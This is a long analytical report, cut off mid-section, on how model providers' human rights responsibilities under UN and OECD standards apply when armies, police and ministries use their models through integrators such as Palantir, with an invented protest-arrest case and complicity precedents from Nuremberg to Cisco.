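# Human rights due diligence when AI models reach end users through intermediary integrators

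## How do AI models reach armies and police through other companies?

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents and reduces harm to people's rights, and accounts for what it has done. The practice developed around industries such as mining, oil and clothing, and AI developers now face the same expectation. But armies, intelligence services, police forces and immigration agencies often get AI models through an integrator, a company that builds another company's model into its own product and sells it to them. The model provider, which developed the model and licenses it or sells access to it, may never deal with the end user.

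There are ordinary commercial reasons to supply AI models to armies and police through an integrator. Government buyers require security accreditations and have procurement rules that newcomers are slow to satisfy. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) made this point about Washington, where companies skilled in public-sector contracting have a head start. An integrator may also have the agency's data on its platform already. A language model has no access on its own to a police force's case files or an army's drone footage, so somebody has to connect it to that data, control who may see what, and display the answers.

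### From the provider to the people affected

The provider trained the model and knows its test results, common errors and safeguards. It signs a contract with a cloud host, an integrator, or both. The cloud host owns the data centres where the model runs. It knows how much computing its customers use because it bills them for it, but whether it can read what they type depends on the arrangement. The integrator signs with the cloud host for computing, sometimes with the provider for the model, and with the government agency for the finished product. Its engineers decide which databases the model can search and what standing instructions it gets, so the integrator knows what the product is for. Only the agency knows what its officers asked, what the model returned and what they did in response. The people affected are not party to any of these contracts, and someone whom a border officer detains,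 or whose house stands next to a target, will usually not learn that a model was involved.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same chain in commerce. Developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know about failures that a company further up the chain has already found. No party has all the information, partly because of commercial confidentiality. In other cases a supplier has introduced a risk without noticing, or the risk appears only when different companies' components are combined. Microsoft, itself a large cloud host, funded the research, though the conclusion that regulation should reach suppliers as well as users does not obviously favour the company.

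Their examples are banks, online platforms and data protection, and the military case differs in two ways. First, because of official secrecy, an integrator may know exactly how an agency uses a model but have no legal right to tell the provider. Second, the integrator may well have more bargaining power than the developer, because it holds the accreditation and has the relationship with the customer. Reed and colleagues observe that intermediaries are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer.

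The gaps are also likely to grow as agencies move from chatbots to AI agents, which take long series of actions with little supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the differences in information between model providers, the companies that build systems on the models, and those that use the systems. They are writing about the European Union's AI Act, but their reasoning also applies to armies and police, because a provider can learn less from tests before release about a system that will choose its own steps while running on someone else's data.

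### Five delivery routes

A model can travel down this chain in several ways, and the main difference between them is whose computers run it.

The simplest route is the provider's own interface. The integrator's software sends requests over the internet to the provider's servers, and the model stays on those servers. On a commercial cloud marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock, the integrator picks from several providers' models, and the cloud company runs the model and bills the integrator. A government cloud works in much the same way, but with stricter security and tighter limits on who may work there, and a classified cloud is also cut off from the public internet. Some agencies want the model on their own servers, so the provider or the integrator installs a copy on site.

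The remaining route is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for others to download. Meta distributes its Llama models this way. According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* (2024), Meta had recently opened them to defence partners.

| Route | Who runs the model | Where the integrator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own interface | The provider | From the provider |
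| Commercial cloud marketplace | The cloud host | From the cloud host, often with the provider's licence terms attached |
| Government or classified cloud | The cloud host, or an integrator with its own accredited environment | From the cloud host or the provider |
| Customer's own servers | The agency, or the integrator on its behalf | From the provider or a reseller |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who has the file | From a public download, under a standard licence |

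What the provider can see generally shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom.

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership to give US intelligence and defence agencies access to Anthropic's Claude models (*Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, 2024). Anthropic was the provider. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, was the integrator and offered Claude 3 and 3.5 inside its AI Platform. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud, including SageMaker, its managed service for running AI models. The models ran in a Palantir environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the Defense Department requires for data up to the "secret" level. The companies listed uses such as document review, finding patterns in large amounts of data and helping officials decide in "time-sensitive situations".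 Palantir's chief technology officer spoke of serving the US government "and its allies", which leaves open who the other end users might be. The announcement is a sales document and doesn't include contract terms or explain who could read what officials typed. Claude later became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military platform, until the Defense Department dropped Anthropic's products in 2026. Anthropic also had a direct contract with the department, so a provider can supply the same end user both directly and through an integrator.

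### The standards

The main international standard for companies in this position is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They have three parts, usually called pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and deal with any harm they are involved in. People who suffer abuse should have access to a remedy, through the courts or by other means.

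The UN Guiding Principles are soft law. Governments endorse them, but no court enforces them directly, and by their own terms they create no new obligations under international law. Under the Principles, a company's responsibility still goes beyond complying with national law, and it does not depend on whether the state meets its own obligations. Most of the document describes the state as a protector that keeps business in check. When the end user is an army or a police force, however, the state is the customer and possibly the abuser, and it may also regulate the provider. Government approval of a sale therefore cannot settle whether the provider has met its responsibility.

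The provider is still in scope when an integrator stands between it and the end user. Principle 13 covers harm that a company causes or contributes to, and harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship. Under the commentary, these relationships include those with entities in the company's value chain and with state bodies. How much a company has to do depends heavily on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it.

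The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies, has a parallel standard. Its *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* (2023), which date back to 1976, are recommendations from governments to companies, and observance is "voluntary and not legally enforceable". The governments, however, commit to setting up National Contact Points, offices that promote the Guidelines and handle complaints about companies that ignore them. The chapter on technology covers sale and licensing, so it applies to a model licence. In the provider's favour, the Guidelines add that action by companies on harm by a business partner "is not intended to shift responsibility" away from whoever causes the harm.

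Both texts predate the large-scale sale of language models to armies. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies the Guidelines to AI and sorts companies into three groups by what they do. The first group supplies inputs and includes cloud hosts. Most of the advice applies to the second group, companies that build or adapt a model or operate a system for customers, which includes both the provider and the integrator. The third group only uses AI in its own business. Distributing open-source software counts as deployment, so a provider that only publishes weights is still covered.

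The same guidance has advice on "sales partners", companies that "buy, distribute, integrate, and resell" products to end customers. That is a fair description of an AI integrator, and the OECD recommends open communication along the whole sales channel. But the guidance is written for companies, so an army, which knows most about how the product is actually used, is outside its main audience.

### The steps of due diligence

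In the OECD's version the process has six parts:

1. Adopt a policy on responsible conduct and build it into management, so that particular people answer for it.
2. Identify and assess the harm that the company's operations, products or services have done or might do.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, where appropriate.

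The UN Guiding Principles have the same content but arrange it slightly differently. Assessing, acting, tracking and communicating make up due diligence proper, and the policy commitment and remedy accompany it. Neither version has a company finish one step before starting the next. A company should start due diligence while the parties are still structuring the contract, and reassess before major decisions and whenever circumstances change. For a model provider, that could mean reassessing when it releases a new version of the model or when a customer goes to war.

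In principle, the assessment covers every internationally recognised human right, but some are at much greater risk than others when the end users are armies and police. The right to life is at stake whenever a model helps to select targets or assess threats. In armed conflict, what this right protects depends on international humanitarian law (the law of war), which permits attacks on enemy fighters and forbids attacks directed at civilians. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect that law as well. Privacy suffers when a model lets an agency search and combine more personal records than any team of analysts could. The OECD's examples of harm on a serious scale include a system that monitors a target group's movements and daily habits so that others can act against them.

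A model can affect people's right to liberty when its output contributes to an arrest, a bail decision or immigration detention. Any of these uses can also be discriminatory if the model's errors fall more heavily on one ethnic or religious group. The effect on freedom of assembly is easier to overlook. When police can identify everyone at a demonstration from video or phone records, some people will stay at home, which harms freedom of assembly even if no one is arrested.

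### What the provider is supposed to know

Under Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company should work out which people its business could harm, and how, in the setting where it operates. It should consult those people, and afterwards it should use indicators and outside feedback to check whether its measures worked. All of these steps assume that the company can find out how people use its product. A provider whose model sits inside an integrator's classified platform cannot send an inspector there, as a clothing brand can to a factory, and it may not know which operations to ask about.

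On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* (2026), an Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether this was true, and the question caused immediate alarm at the Pentagon. Anthropic has disputed that the executive meant to express disapproval of any particular operation. Regardless of the executive's intent, Anthropic, the provider, had to ask Palantir, the integrator, whether its own model had been used in the raid.

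Under the standards, a company with too many business relationships to examine may start with the riskiest, and the OECD acknowledges that the maker of a general-purpose model may have links to harm through hundreds or thousands of them. This is little help to a provider with a defence integrator, because the OECD lists law enforcement, intelligence agencies and conflict zones among the things to look at when scoping risk, which makes this relationship one of the first to examine. The obstacle is secrecy, which most of the standards' allowances do not address. Where a company cannot consult the people affected, the United Nations text suggests consulting independent experts and human rights defenders instead. They can describe an army's record, but they are unlikely to know how its officers are using a model.

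Still, a provider can know quite a lot without seeing any of that. If it licenses a model for a military intelligence platform, it knows roughly what armies do with such platforms, and it can read public reports on how the army in question behaves. An intermediary hinders the provider less in assessing the risks before a sale than in finding out what happened afterwards. The provider may be able to judge that a deal is dangerous but not be able to tell, after a particular raid or arrest, whether its model played any part.

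## When does a provider contribute to an abuse, and when is it only linked to it?

Suppose a provider finds out that police used its model in a wrongful arrest. If the provider contributed to the arrest, it owes the arrested person some form of remedy. If its product is directly linked to the arrest but the provider didn't contribute, it doesn't owe a remedy, but it should still press the other parties to remedy the harm. The number of companies between the provider and the police matters much less than what the provider knew, or should have known, and what it did about it.

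### The three kinds of involvement

The three kinds of involvement come from Principle 13 of the UN Guiding Principles. Principle 19 covers the appropriate action in each case, and Principle 22 covers remedy. The Principles leave "cause" and "contribute" largely undefined, so the definitions below follow the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018), the general guidance that its AI guidance builds on.

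| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own activities are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it, or cooperate in providing it |
| Contribute | The company's activities produce the harm together with someone else's, or cause, facilitate or incentivise another party to do it | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Provide it, or cooperate in providing it, according to its share |
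| Directly linked | The company has not contributed, but a business relationship connects its product to the harm | Use leverage on the party doing the harm | Not required, though the company may take part |

Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. Under the commentary to Principle 13, a company's activities include omissions as well as actions, so a provider can contribute to an abuse by failing to act.

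A provider's involvement has to be classified separately for each harm. A model provider will hardly ever cause an arrest on its own, since an arrest takes police officers, but it may cause other harms. In one example in the OECD's AI guidance, a company trains a generative model partly on its users' private data without properly telling them, and the model then leaks some of that data in its answers. The company has caused the harm to their privacy by itself. If such a model gave police a protester's home address, the provider would have caused the leak but might be only linked to the arrest.

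### The argument about banks

Much of the detail on where contribution begins comes from banking. In January 2017 the Thun Group, a group of large banks that includes Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a discussion paper on the Guiding Principles. *Contribution and direct linkage to human rights impacts through bank finance*, by the campaign group BankTrack, quotes the paper's central claim that a bank would generally not contribute to harm from its clients' operations, because that harm does not occur as part of the bank's own activities. On this view a bank would almost never owe remedy to people harmed by its clients. A model provider could make almost the same argument, that it only supplies a model and the ministry makes the arrests.

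In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, John Ruggie (2017) rejected the claim that only a bank's "own activities" can count as contributing. He found no basis for it in the Guiding Principles, which he had produced as the UN's special representative on business and human rights. He described a continuum between contribution and linkage. A company's place on it depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known about the harm, and the quality of its efforts to reduce it.

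The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, took the same position later in 2017, when it answered questions from BankTrack. The banks moderated their own position slightly at a meeting in June 2017, according to BankTrack's *How banks contribute to human rights abuses*.

OHCHR wrote its advice for corporate and investment banks, so applying it to AI is an analogy, though I think a fairly good one. Banks and model providers both sell a general input, and the client decides how to use it. The main weakness of the analogy is that a provider may have less access to information. A bank can require a borrower to show its accounts before lending, but a provider may be dealing with an integrator that has no right to disclose what its customer does.

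### What counts as contributing

A company can contribute to an abuse by incentivising harm or by facilitating it. Incentivising requires a specific act that makes the client more likely to do harm, and a business relationship alone is not normally enough. OHCHR's example is a bank that advises a client to cut costs on an infrastructure project in a way that makes nearby communities much more likely to lose their livelihoods. A provider might do something similar by offering a police platform a discount that grows with the number of people the platform flags.

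Facilitating is the more likely route for a provider and is harder to define. In OHCHR's account, a bank facilitates harm when it adds to the conditions that let someone else cause it. A loan does this if the bank knew or should have known about a risk with a particular client or project and did nothing to get the client to deal with it. Lending alone is not enough. If the bank finances a project with a clear risk of forced displacement and never raises the matter, it may have contributed to any displacement that follows. If it takes reasonable steps and the client displaces people anyway, the bank is in principle only linked to the harm.

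Contribution therefore depends on the company's conduct and not on the outcome. If a careful provider and a careless one supplied the same model to the same ministry, and the same arrests followed, only the careless one would owe remedy. OHCHR reasons that a test based on outcomes would make a bank a contributor to every harm connected with its products, however hard the bank had tried to prevent it, and would give companies less reason to try. However, a written policy is not enough to count as trying if the company's staff ignore it.

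The OECD adds a threshold: a contribution must be substantial, which excludes "minor or trivial" ones. Its 2018 guidance suggests three factors for judging this:

- how far the company's activity increased the risk of the harm
- how foreseeable the harm was
- how far anything the company did reduced the risk

The guidance gives the example of a retailer that sets a delivery deadline it knows is unrealistic and also restricts subcontracting. The deadline raises the risk of excessive overtime at the factory, and the retailer could foresee this from earlier orders. If the retailer did nothing to reduce the risk, it may be contributing to the overtime, even though the factory's managers impose it.

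OHCHR points out in a footnote that the UN Guiding Principles have no such threshold, but it expects the practical difference to be small. An action with only a trivial effect on the client does not make the abuse more likely, so it would not be a contribution. There could still be a difference in borderline cases. For example, a provider's model might only translate social media posts for a police platform, while other software picks out the suspects. The provider might then have made a small contribution under the UN text and owe a small share of remedy, but owe none under the OECD's.

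### The OECD's surveillance scenario

In its AI guidance of February 2026, the OECD applies the test to Company X, which develops and sells an AI system that watches workers through cameras, emails and internal messages. The system can flag fatigue, aggression towards colleagues or frequent negative remarks about the employer. Company A buys it for a warehouse. Authorities have reportedly fined Company A for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. Company A uses the system's analysis of employees' sentiment in deciding to dismiss people it believes are organising a union.

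The OECD concludes that Company X is contributing to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to lead to harm, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made the harm more likely.

In the contrasting version, an academic institution gets access to the same system for a study of worker productivity, but then also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. Company X did not "substantially facilitate" this harm. The OECD doesn't name the category that applies instead, but it is presumably direct linkage, since the institution used Company X's product to do the monitoring.

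The software is identical in both versions and lacks the same safeguards, but the results differ because the misuse was foreseeable in only one. The institution gave a harmless purpose and had no record that should have worried the seller. The OECD changes both the stated purpose and the customer's record, so the two scenarios can't show whether either change would be enough alone. They do suggest that weak safeguards do not make a seller a contributor when it had no reason to expect misuse by that customer.

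This result is generous to a company selling software that can flag workers for complaining about their employer. A dishonest customer can always claim a harmless purpose. The OECD elsewhere tells companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and an employer with access to such a system would arguably use it against its own staff.

None of the OECD's scenarios includes an army, a police force or an integrator, so a provider whose integrator serves the military or police has to work from an example about a warehouse. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch expressed disappointment that the final text does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

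### Harm several companies away

A company can be directly linked to a harm without having a contract with whoever causes it. In the OECD's standard example, a company whose products contain cobalt mined by children can be directly linked to the child labour, even though a smelter, a minerals trader and a mining company stand in between. The rule also applies downstream, as when a model passes from its provider to the provider's customers and then to their customers. Ruggie (2016) wrote that a company's responsibility extends to entities "up and down" its value chain, and OHCHR gives the example of a bank client that uses the bank's money to fund another business, which then causes harm.

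The test requires a connection between the product and the harm itself, not just a business relationship with the abuser. If an interior ministry uses a model to answer letters about passports but picks out protesters to arrest from paper files, the provider's product has no direct link to the arrests. This distinction is sensible in principle, but a provider that cannot see what the ministry does with its model will struggle to apply it.

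A company can also be involved without having any leverage. Distance from the end user may be a sign of weak leverage, and weak leverage limits what the company can do about the harm, but the harm is still within its responsibility in either case. Ruggie objected to the Thun Group's use of "proximity" for a similar reason. The banks had treated a loan for a specific project as closer to harm than a general corporate loan, and so needing more checks. The word does not appear in the Guiding Principles, and Ruggie thought the checks should depend on the risk.

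A company that is only linked to an abuse can come to contribute to it by failing to act. If a bank learns of an abuse linked to its lending and takes no reasonable steps for a long time, OHCHR considers that it could eventually be facilitating the abuse, and so contributing to it. The OECD applied this idea to AI with the example of a company that trains a skin cancer detector on images from a data supplier. The supplier's workers label graphic images, and many report damage to their mental health, but the supplier gives them no support. The AI company is at first only linked to this harm, but it may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying and does nothing.

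Neither organisation sets a deadline, so a company can argue that it was still investigating, though that argument gets weaker each time it renews the contract.

### An arrest list at an interior ministry

In this invented case, a provider licenses a general language model to an integrator, which builds it into a records platform and sells the platform to an interior ministry. After a peaceful march against a new law, ministry staff load two million social media posts and a month of phone location data into the platform. The model identifies who called for the march, who offered lifts and who probably attended, and it drafts a list of 300 names. Police arrest 120 of the people on it.

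The ministry causes this harm. If the integrator built the list-making feature at the ministry's request, it contributes to the harm. Local law may well permit the arrests, but where national law conflicts with international standards, the OECD advises companies to avoid contributing to "the use of AI systems to repress peaceful protest". It is less clear whether the provider contributes to the harm or is only linked to it.

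**No knowledge.** Before the sale, the provider asked the integrator who would use the platform and for what. The integrator said the ministry wanted to search its archives. The provider looked for reports of abuse by the ministry and found none, and its usage policy forbids tracking protesters. The provider is directly linked to the arrests, much like Company X with the academic institution. It owes the detainees no remedy, but once it learns of the arrests it should use whatever leverage it has. Its lack of knowledge counts in its favor because it made reasonable checks. If it had made no checks, its responsibility would depend on what reasonable checks would have found.

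**Prior reports of abuse.** Now suppose two human rights organisations had already published reports that this ministry used phone records to find and detain protesters. Nothing else changes, and the provider goes ahead without extra conditions. It knew or should have known about the risk and did nothing, so it is probably contributing. The integrator's good reputation is a weak defence, because under the OECD's 2018 guidance companies should decide which business relationships to examine by their risk, whatever the strength of the connection. The provider would have a better case if the integrator had hidden the ministry's identity from it, or if the provider had made the integrator remove searches for named people from the ministry's version and had checked that this was done. If the ministry then found a way round the restriction, the provider would in principle be only linked to the abuse.

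**Custom tuning.** Suppose the ministry again has a clean record, but the integrator asks the provider to fine-tune the model (train it further) on old police files so that it gets better at telling organisers from people who merely attended. The provider's engineers do the work. This is the clearest case of contribution, because the intended use is itself likely to lead to harm and the provider has made the model better at it. The provider also knows more than before, since engineers who train a model on police files learn what it is for. If they had instead tuned the model to read the local language, the provider would probably remain only linked, unless it had some other reason to expect abuse.

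**Ignored warnings.** In the last version, there is no record of earlier abuse, the model is untuned and the provider made its checks. A month after the arrests, a lawyer for the detainees sends the provider a copy of the list and evidence that its model drafted it. The provider is still only linked to the abuse. It passes the letter to its legal department, renews the integrator's licence and never replies. By the time the ministry draws up its next list, the provider is probably contributing to the abuse.

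OHCHR's examples of reasonable steps for a bank are raising the issue with the client's leadership, persuading other banks to join in, and making further finance conditional on a correction. A provider could similarly make licence renewal conditional on removing the feature. The OECD also mentions restricting updates, customer support or servers after a sale, which a provider can do if it still supplies them.

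It is less clear which arrests the provider in this version would be responsible for. OHCHR says the inactive bank facilitates the "continuance" of an abuse, which suggests that the provider has contributed to arrests made after the warning, and perhaps to the continued detention of the first 120 people, but not to their original arrest.

### Who owes the detainees what

Principle 22 applies where companies "identify that they have caused or contributed" to harm, so the provider is the first to judge its own involvement. If it disputes that it caused or contributed to the harm, OHCHR does not expect it to provide remedy until a court or another binding process requires it to, although it should cooperate in good faith with legitimate proceedings. Courts use separate tests to decide whether a provider is legally complicit. A detainee would have to discover that a model drafted the list, find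 out whose model it was, and show what the provider knew, but the provider and the integrator hold most of that evidence.

If the provider accepts that it contributed, it owes remedy appropriate to its share of the responsibility. OHCHR declines to give a formula for the shares and leaves them to the remedy process in each case. The ministry should bear the main responsibility here because it is the party most directly involved, but a ministry that jails peaceful protesters is unlikely to compensate them. OHCHR says it may be unreasonable for one willing company to carry the whole burden, because the others would then have a reason to deny responsibility. It still expects that company to remedy its own contribution, and it leaves open how to do this without excusing the others.

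A provider cannot release anyone from prison, but it can offer several of the possible remedies the OECD names, such as compensation, payment for medical care or legal help, a public acknowledgement of what happened, and shutting down the system. It could also give a court or an investigator any records it has of how the list came about, which might help the detainees' lawyers more than an apology would.

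A provider that is only linked to an abuse has no duty to provide remedy itself, but the OECD still expects it to use its leverage to get its business partner to provide remedy or cooperate in it. This difference explains why the banks disputed whether they contribute to abuses or are only linked to them. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy* complains that the Thun Group's paper moved the discussion back to whether banks can contribute to harm at all, and away from how they might remedy it when they do.

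### Is a general-purpose model like electricity?

Providers can object that their position is like a power company's. The company's electricity runs the computers that the interior ministry uses to produce the arrest list, yet hardly anyone would say that the company contributed to the arrests. A general-purpose model likewise serves hospitals, schools and police forces, and the customer decides what to do with it.

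The standards give this argument some support. Under the OECD's 2018 guidance, activities that create "the general conditions" in which harm is possible do not necessarily amount to contribution. To count as contribution, an activity should substantially increase the risk. OHCHR makes a similar allowance for finance, which it calls an important service to commerce. The argument is weaker against direct linkage, because the model read the posts and listed the names, so the product is much more closely connected to the harm than the electricity is.

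One reply is that providers, unlike electricity suppliers, can customise their product for a particular use. A provider that has tuned a model to identify the organisers of a march, or whose engineers have helped the integrator build that feature, is no longer supplying only general conditions. This fully answers the objection in those cases, but it does not apply to a provider that sold everyone the same model.

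Another reply is that a hosted model is a continuing service, which the provider maintains and can change or suspend. A power company can also cut off a customer, but it cannot stop the arrest list without turning off the heating too. A model provider may be able to block one use or one customer without affecting the rest. How far it can do this depends on how the model is delivered. If the provider has published the model's weights for download, it has no service to withdraw, and this reply mostly fails.

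Foreseeability is the better answer because it works even for an untuned model. Ruggie used the example of a general corporate loan to a private prison company that faces allegations of severe abuse. The bank should investigate very thoroughly and attach strict conditions to the loan. If it lends without doing either, it is "squarely in 'contribution' territory", even though the money is not for any particular prison. Money is at least as general-purpose as a language model, so if a general loan can amount to a contribution, supplying a general model can too.

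Whether a provider contributes also depends on how much its product adds to the risk. Foreseeability alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the power company, which may have read the same reports about the ministry. Electricity adds little to the risk, because every ministry has it, whether or not it arrests protesters. A model that sifts two million posts for names in an afternoon makes a list of 300 people much more likely, because the work would otherwise take a large staff many weeks.

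Under the OECD's factors, the provider can't rule out contribution by arguing that the ministry would have bought a competitor's model anyway. The factors cover how the company's own activity affected the risk, not what a competitor would have done. This argument is harder to dismiss, especially now that capable models are available for download, but if it were a defence, every supplier in a competitive market could use it to avoid a finding of contribution.

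## When does supplying a model amount to legal complicity?

In law, complicity means liability for helping someone else commit a crime or another legal wrong. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often call a company complicit because it made money from an abuse or stayed silent about it. It is also narrower than contributing to an abuse in the sense of the UN Guiding Principles. A provider may have contributed because it should have known about the risk and did nothing, but "should have known" is rarely enough to make anyone an accomplice. The consequences of legal complicity are heavier, though, since executives can go to prison and a court can order a company to pay damages.

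### The elements of aiding and abetting

Most complicity cases against suppliers are about aiding and abetting, which has three elements. Somebody else, the principal, must have committed a crime. The supplier's assistance must have had a substantial effect on that crime. The supplier must also have had the required state of mind, which is knowledge in some courts and purpose in others.

Complicity requires a principal crime, which excludes many of the harms that due diligence covers. Police who collect a city's phone records may violate everyone's privacy without committing an international crime such as torture, a war crime or a crime against humanity. An air strike that kills civilians is not necessarily a war crime either, because the law of war permits some attacks in which the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The principal need not already have been convicted, but a court hearing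 a case against a provider has to find that the crime took place. The court therefore has to judge the conduct of an army or police force that is usually not a party to the case.

The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, gives a good survey of the case law on the other two elements in its ruling on the networking company Cisco, *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023). The Supreme Court has since reversed the ruling, but for reasons of American law that don't affect its account of the international cases. According to the ruling, assistance can take almost any form, including weapons, fuel, money and radios. Courts consider everything the defendant did together, so no single delivery has to be substantial by itself.

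A supplier can be complicit even if its product has lawful uses. Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, gave rebels in Sierra Leone satellite phones and let them use a guesthouse that was also used for peace negotiations. The Special Court for Sierra Leone upheld his conviction in 2013. The judges reasoned that "perfectly innocuous items" can assist crimes, and that the effect of the help matters more than its nature.

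The closest precedents for a model that produces lists of names involve people who identified victims. A tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Waldemar Klingelhoefer, a member of a German killing unit in the Second World War, partly because he had located and handed over lists of Communist officials. The tribunal for Rwanda found that a military chaplain, Emmanuel Rukundo, had substantially assisted killings by identifying Tutsi refugees to soldiers on at least four occasions. Unlike model providers, who normally don't know whom their models will name, both men knew whom they were handing over. This difference matters more for the mental element of complicity than for the effect of the help.

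### Does the help have to be aimed at the crime?

Armies pose a special problem because most of what an army does in a war may be lawful, but any help with the war effort also helps with any crimes the army commits. Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, had sent personnel and supplies to the Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo and carried out the Srebrenica massacre. In February 2013 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted him of aiding those crimes. They required assistance to be "specifically" directed towards the crimes, and they found that his assistance had gone to the war effort in general.

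Under that rule, a provider whose model helps an army with logistics, translation and targeting would be almost immune unless it had tailored something to the crimes. The Sierra Leone judges rejected the rule in Taylor's appeal later that year, and in January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeals chamber rejected it "unequivocally" in Nikola Šainović's case. Cisco still relied on Perišić, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the decision as an outlier.

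General support is still harder to prosecute than tailored support. Even without the rule, a prosecutor must show that the support had a substantial effect on particular crimes and that the supplier knew of them. Both are difficult to show for a product the army uses for everything.

### Knowledge or purpose?

The international tribunals have mostly applied a knowledge standard. The supplier must know that its actions will assist a crime, or be aware of a substantial likelihood that they will. It need not want the crime to happen. It also need not know exactly which crime the perpetrator intends, as long as it is aware that one of several crimes will probably be committed and one of them is. The commentary to the UN Guiding Principles also says that most international criminal judgments support a standard of knowing assistance.

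Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. On a strict reading, a company that sells to a torturer only for the money lacks that purpose, even if it knows about the torture. The US appeals courts for the Second and Fourth Circuits have read the requirement this way.

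The Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for preferring the knowledge standard. The treaty's negotiators had compromised between that existing standard and the specific intent that some states wanted, and Article 10 preserves other international law. The treaty also leaves "purpose" undefined. David Scheffer, who led the American negotiators, reads that word together with the treaty's definition of intent, which includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If he is right, the two standards are nearly the same, and a supplier that knows its customer routinely tortures detainees would meet both.

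The Rome Statute also allows for liability without the purpose of facilitating the crime. Article 25(3)(d) covers someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. The ICC can try only individuals, so in either case the defendant would be an executive or an engineer rather than the company.

### The poison gas suppliers

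The SS used Zyklon B, a pesticide, to murder people in the gas chambers at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, who owned a firm that sold the gas to the SS, along with his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The main question was whether they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. A former employee testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described a proposal to do so. Tesch denied any such knowledge. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who ran the business during Tesch's frequent absences, and both were hanged. It acquitted Drosihn because he had no influence over the sales.

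Tesch's firm distributed the gas, which came from Degesch, a company in which the chemical group IG Farben had a large stake. Tesch, who owned the intermediary, was found guilty, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted directors of IG Farben on the charge about the gas because the evidence did not show that they knew of its criminal use. Their distance from the SS made their knowledge harder to prove, though it was not a defence in itself.

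Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, acted as an intermediary in the 1980s, buying more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol from manufacturers abroad and selling it to Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. The chemical is used in the textile industry, and van Anraat said he thought it was for that, but it is also the main ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish population.

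A court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. In 2007 the appeal judges raised his sentence from 15 years to 17 and found that Iraq's use of mustard gas in the last years of the war had depended decisively on his deliveries. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but shortened the sentence slightly. Dutch law made the prosecutors' task easier because it treats a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result as intending it.

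Alcolac, an American manufacturer of the same chemical, sold thiodiglycol that reached Iraq through a trading company. Kurdish victims sued Alcolac in the United States, but in 2011 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not adequately alleged that the company acted with the purpose of helping Iraq's attacks. The comparison with van Anraat is imperfect because this was a civil claim against a different seller, but it suggests how much a purpose standard protects a manufacturer that sells through others.

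### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party banned in 1999. Members who say that Chinese officials tortured them, and relatives of others who disappeared, sued Cisco in California in 2011. The courts never tested their allegations at trial, but had to assume they were true when deciding whether the case could proceed.

According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a nationwide surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong members online, and Chinese engineers could not yet build one. Cisco won the design work in 2001. Its engineers in San Jose allegedly built software that analysed patterns of Falun Gong activity online to identify individual users, and linked databases of members' profiles so that security officers at every level could search them. They continued to support and upgrade the system for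 years. Nearly all of the 13 plaintiffs alleged that their interrogators used information from it during torture.

The allegations about Cisco's state of mind were unusually detailed. One company presentation allegedly listed *douzheng*, the Party's term for a violent campaign against its enemies, among the system's key purposes. A training session allegedly described Falun Gong members as "viruses". In seven years between 2002 and 2010, shareholders proposed resolutions about human rights abuses, and consultants Cisco had hired sent it compilations of news articles. US State Department reports and major newspapers had also described the torture.

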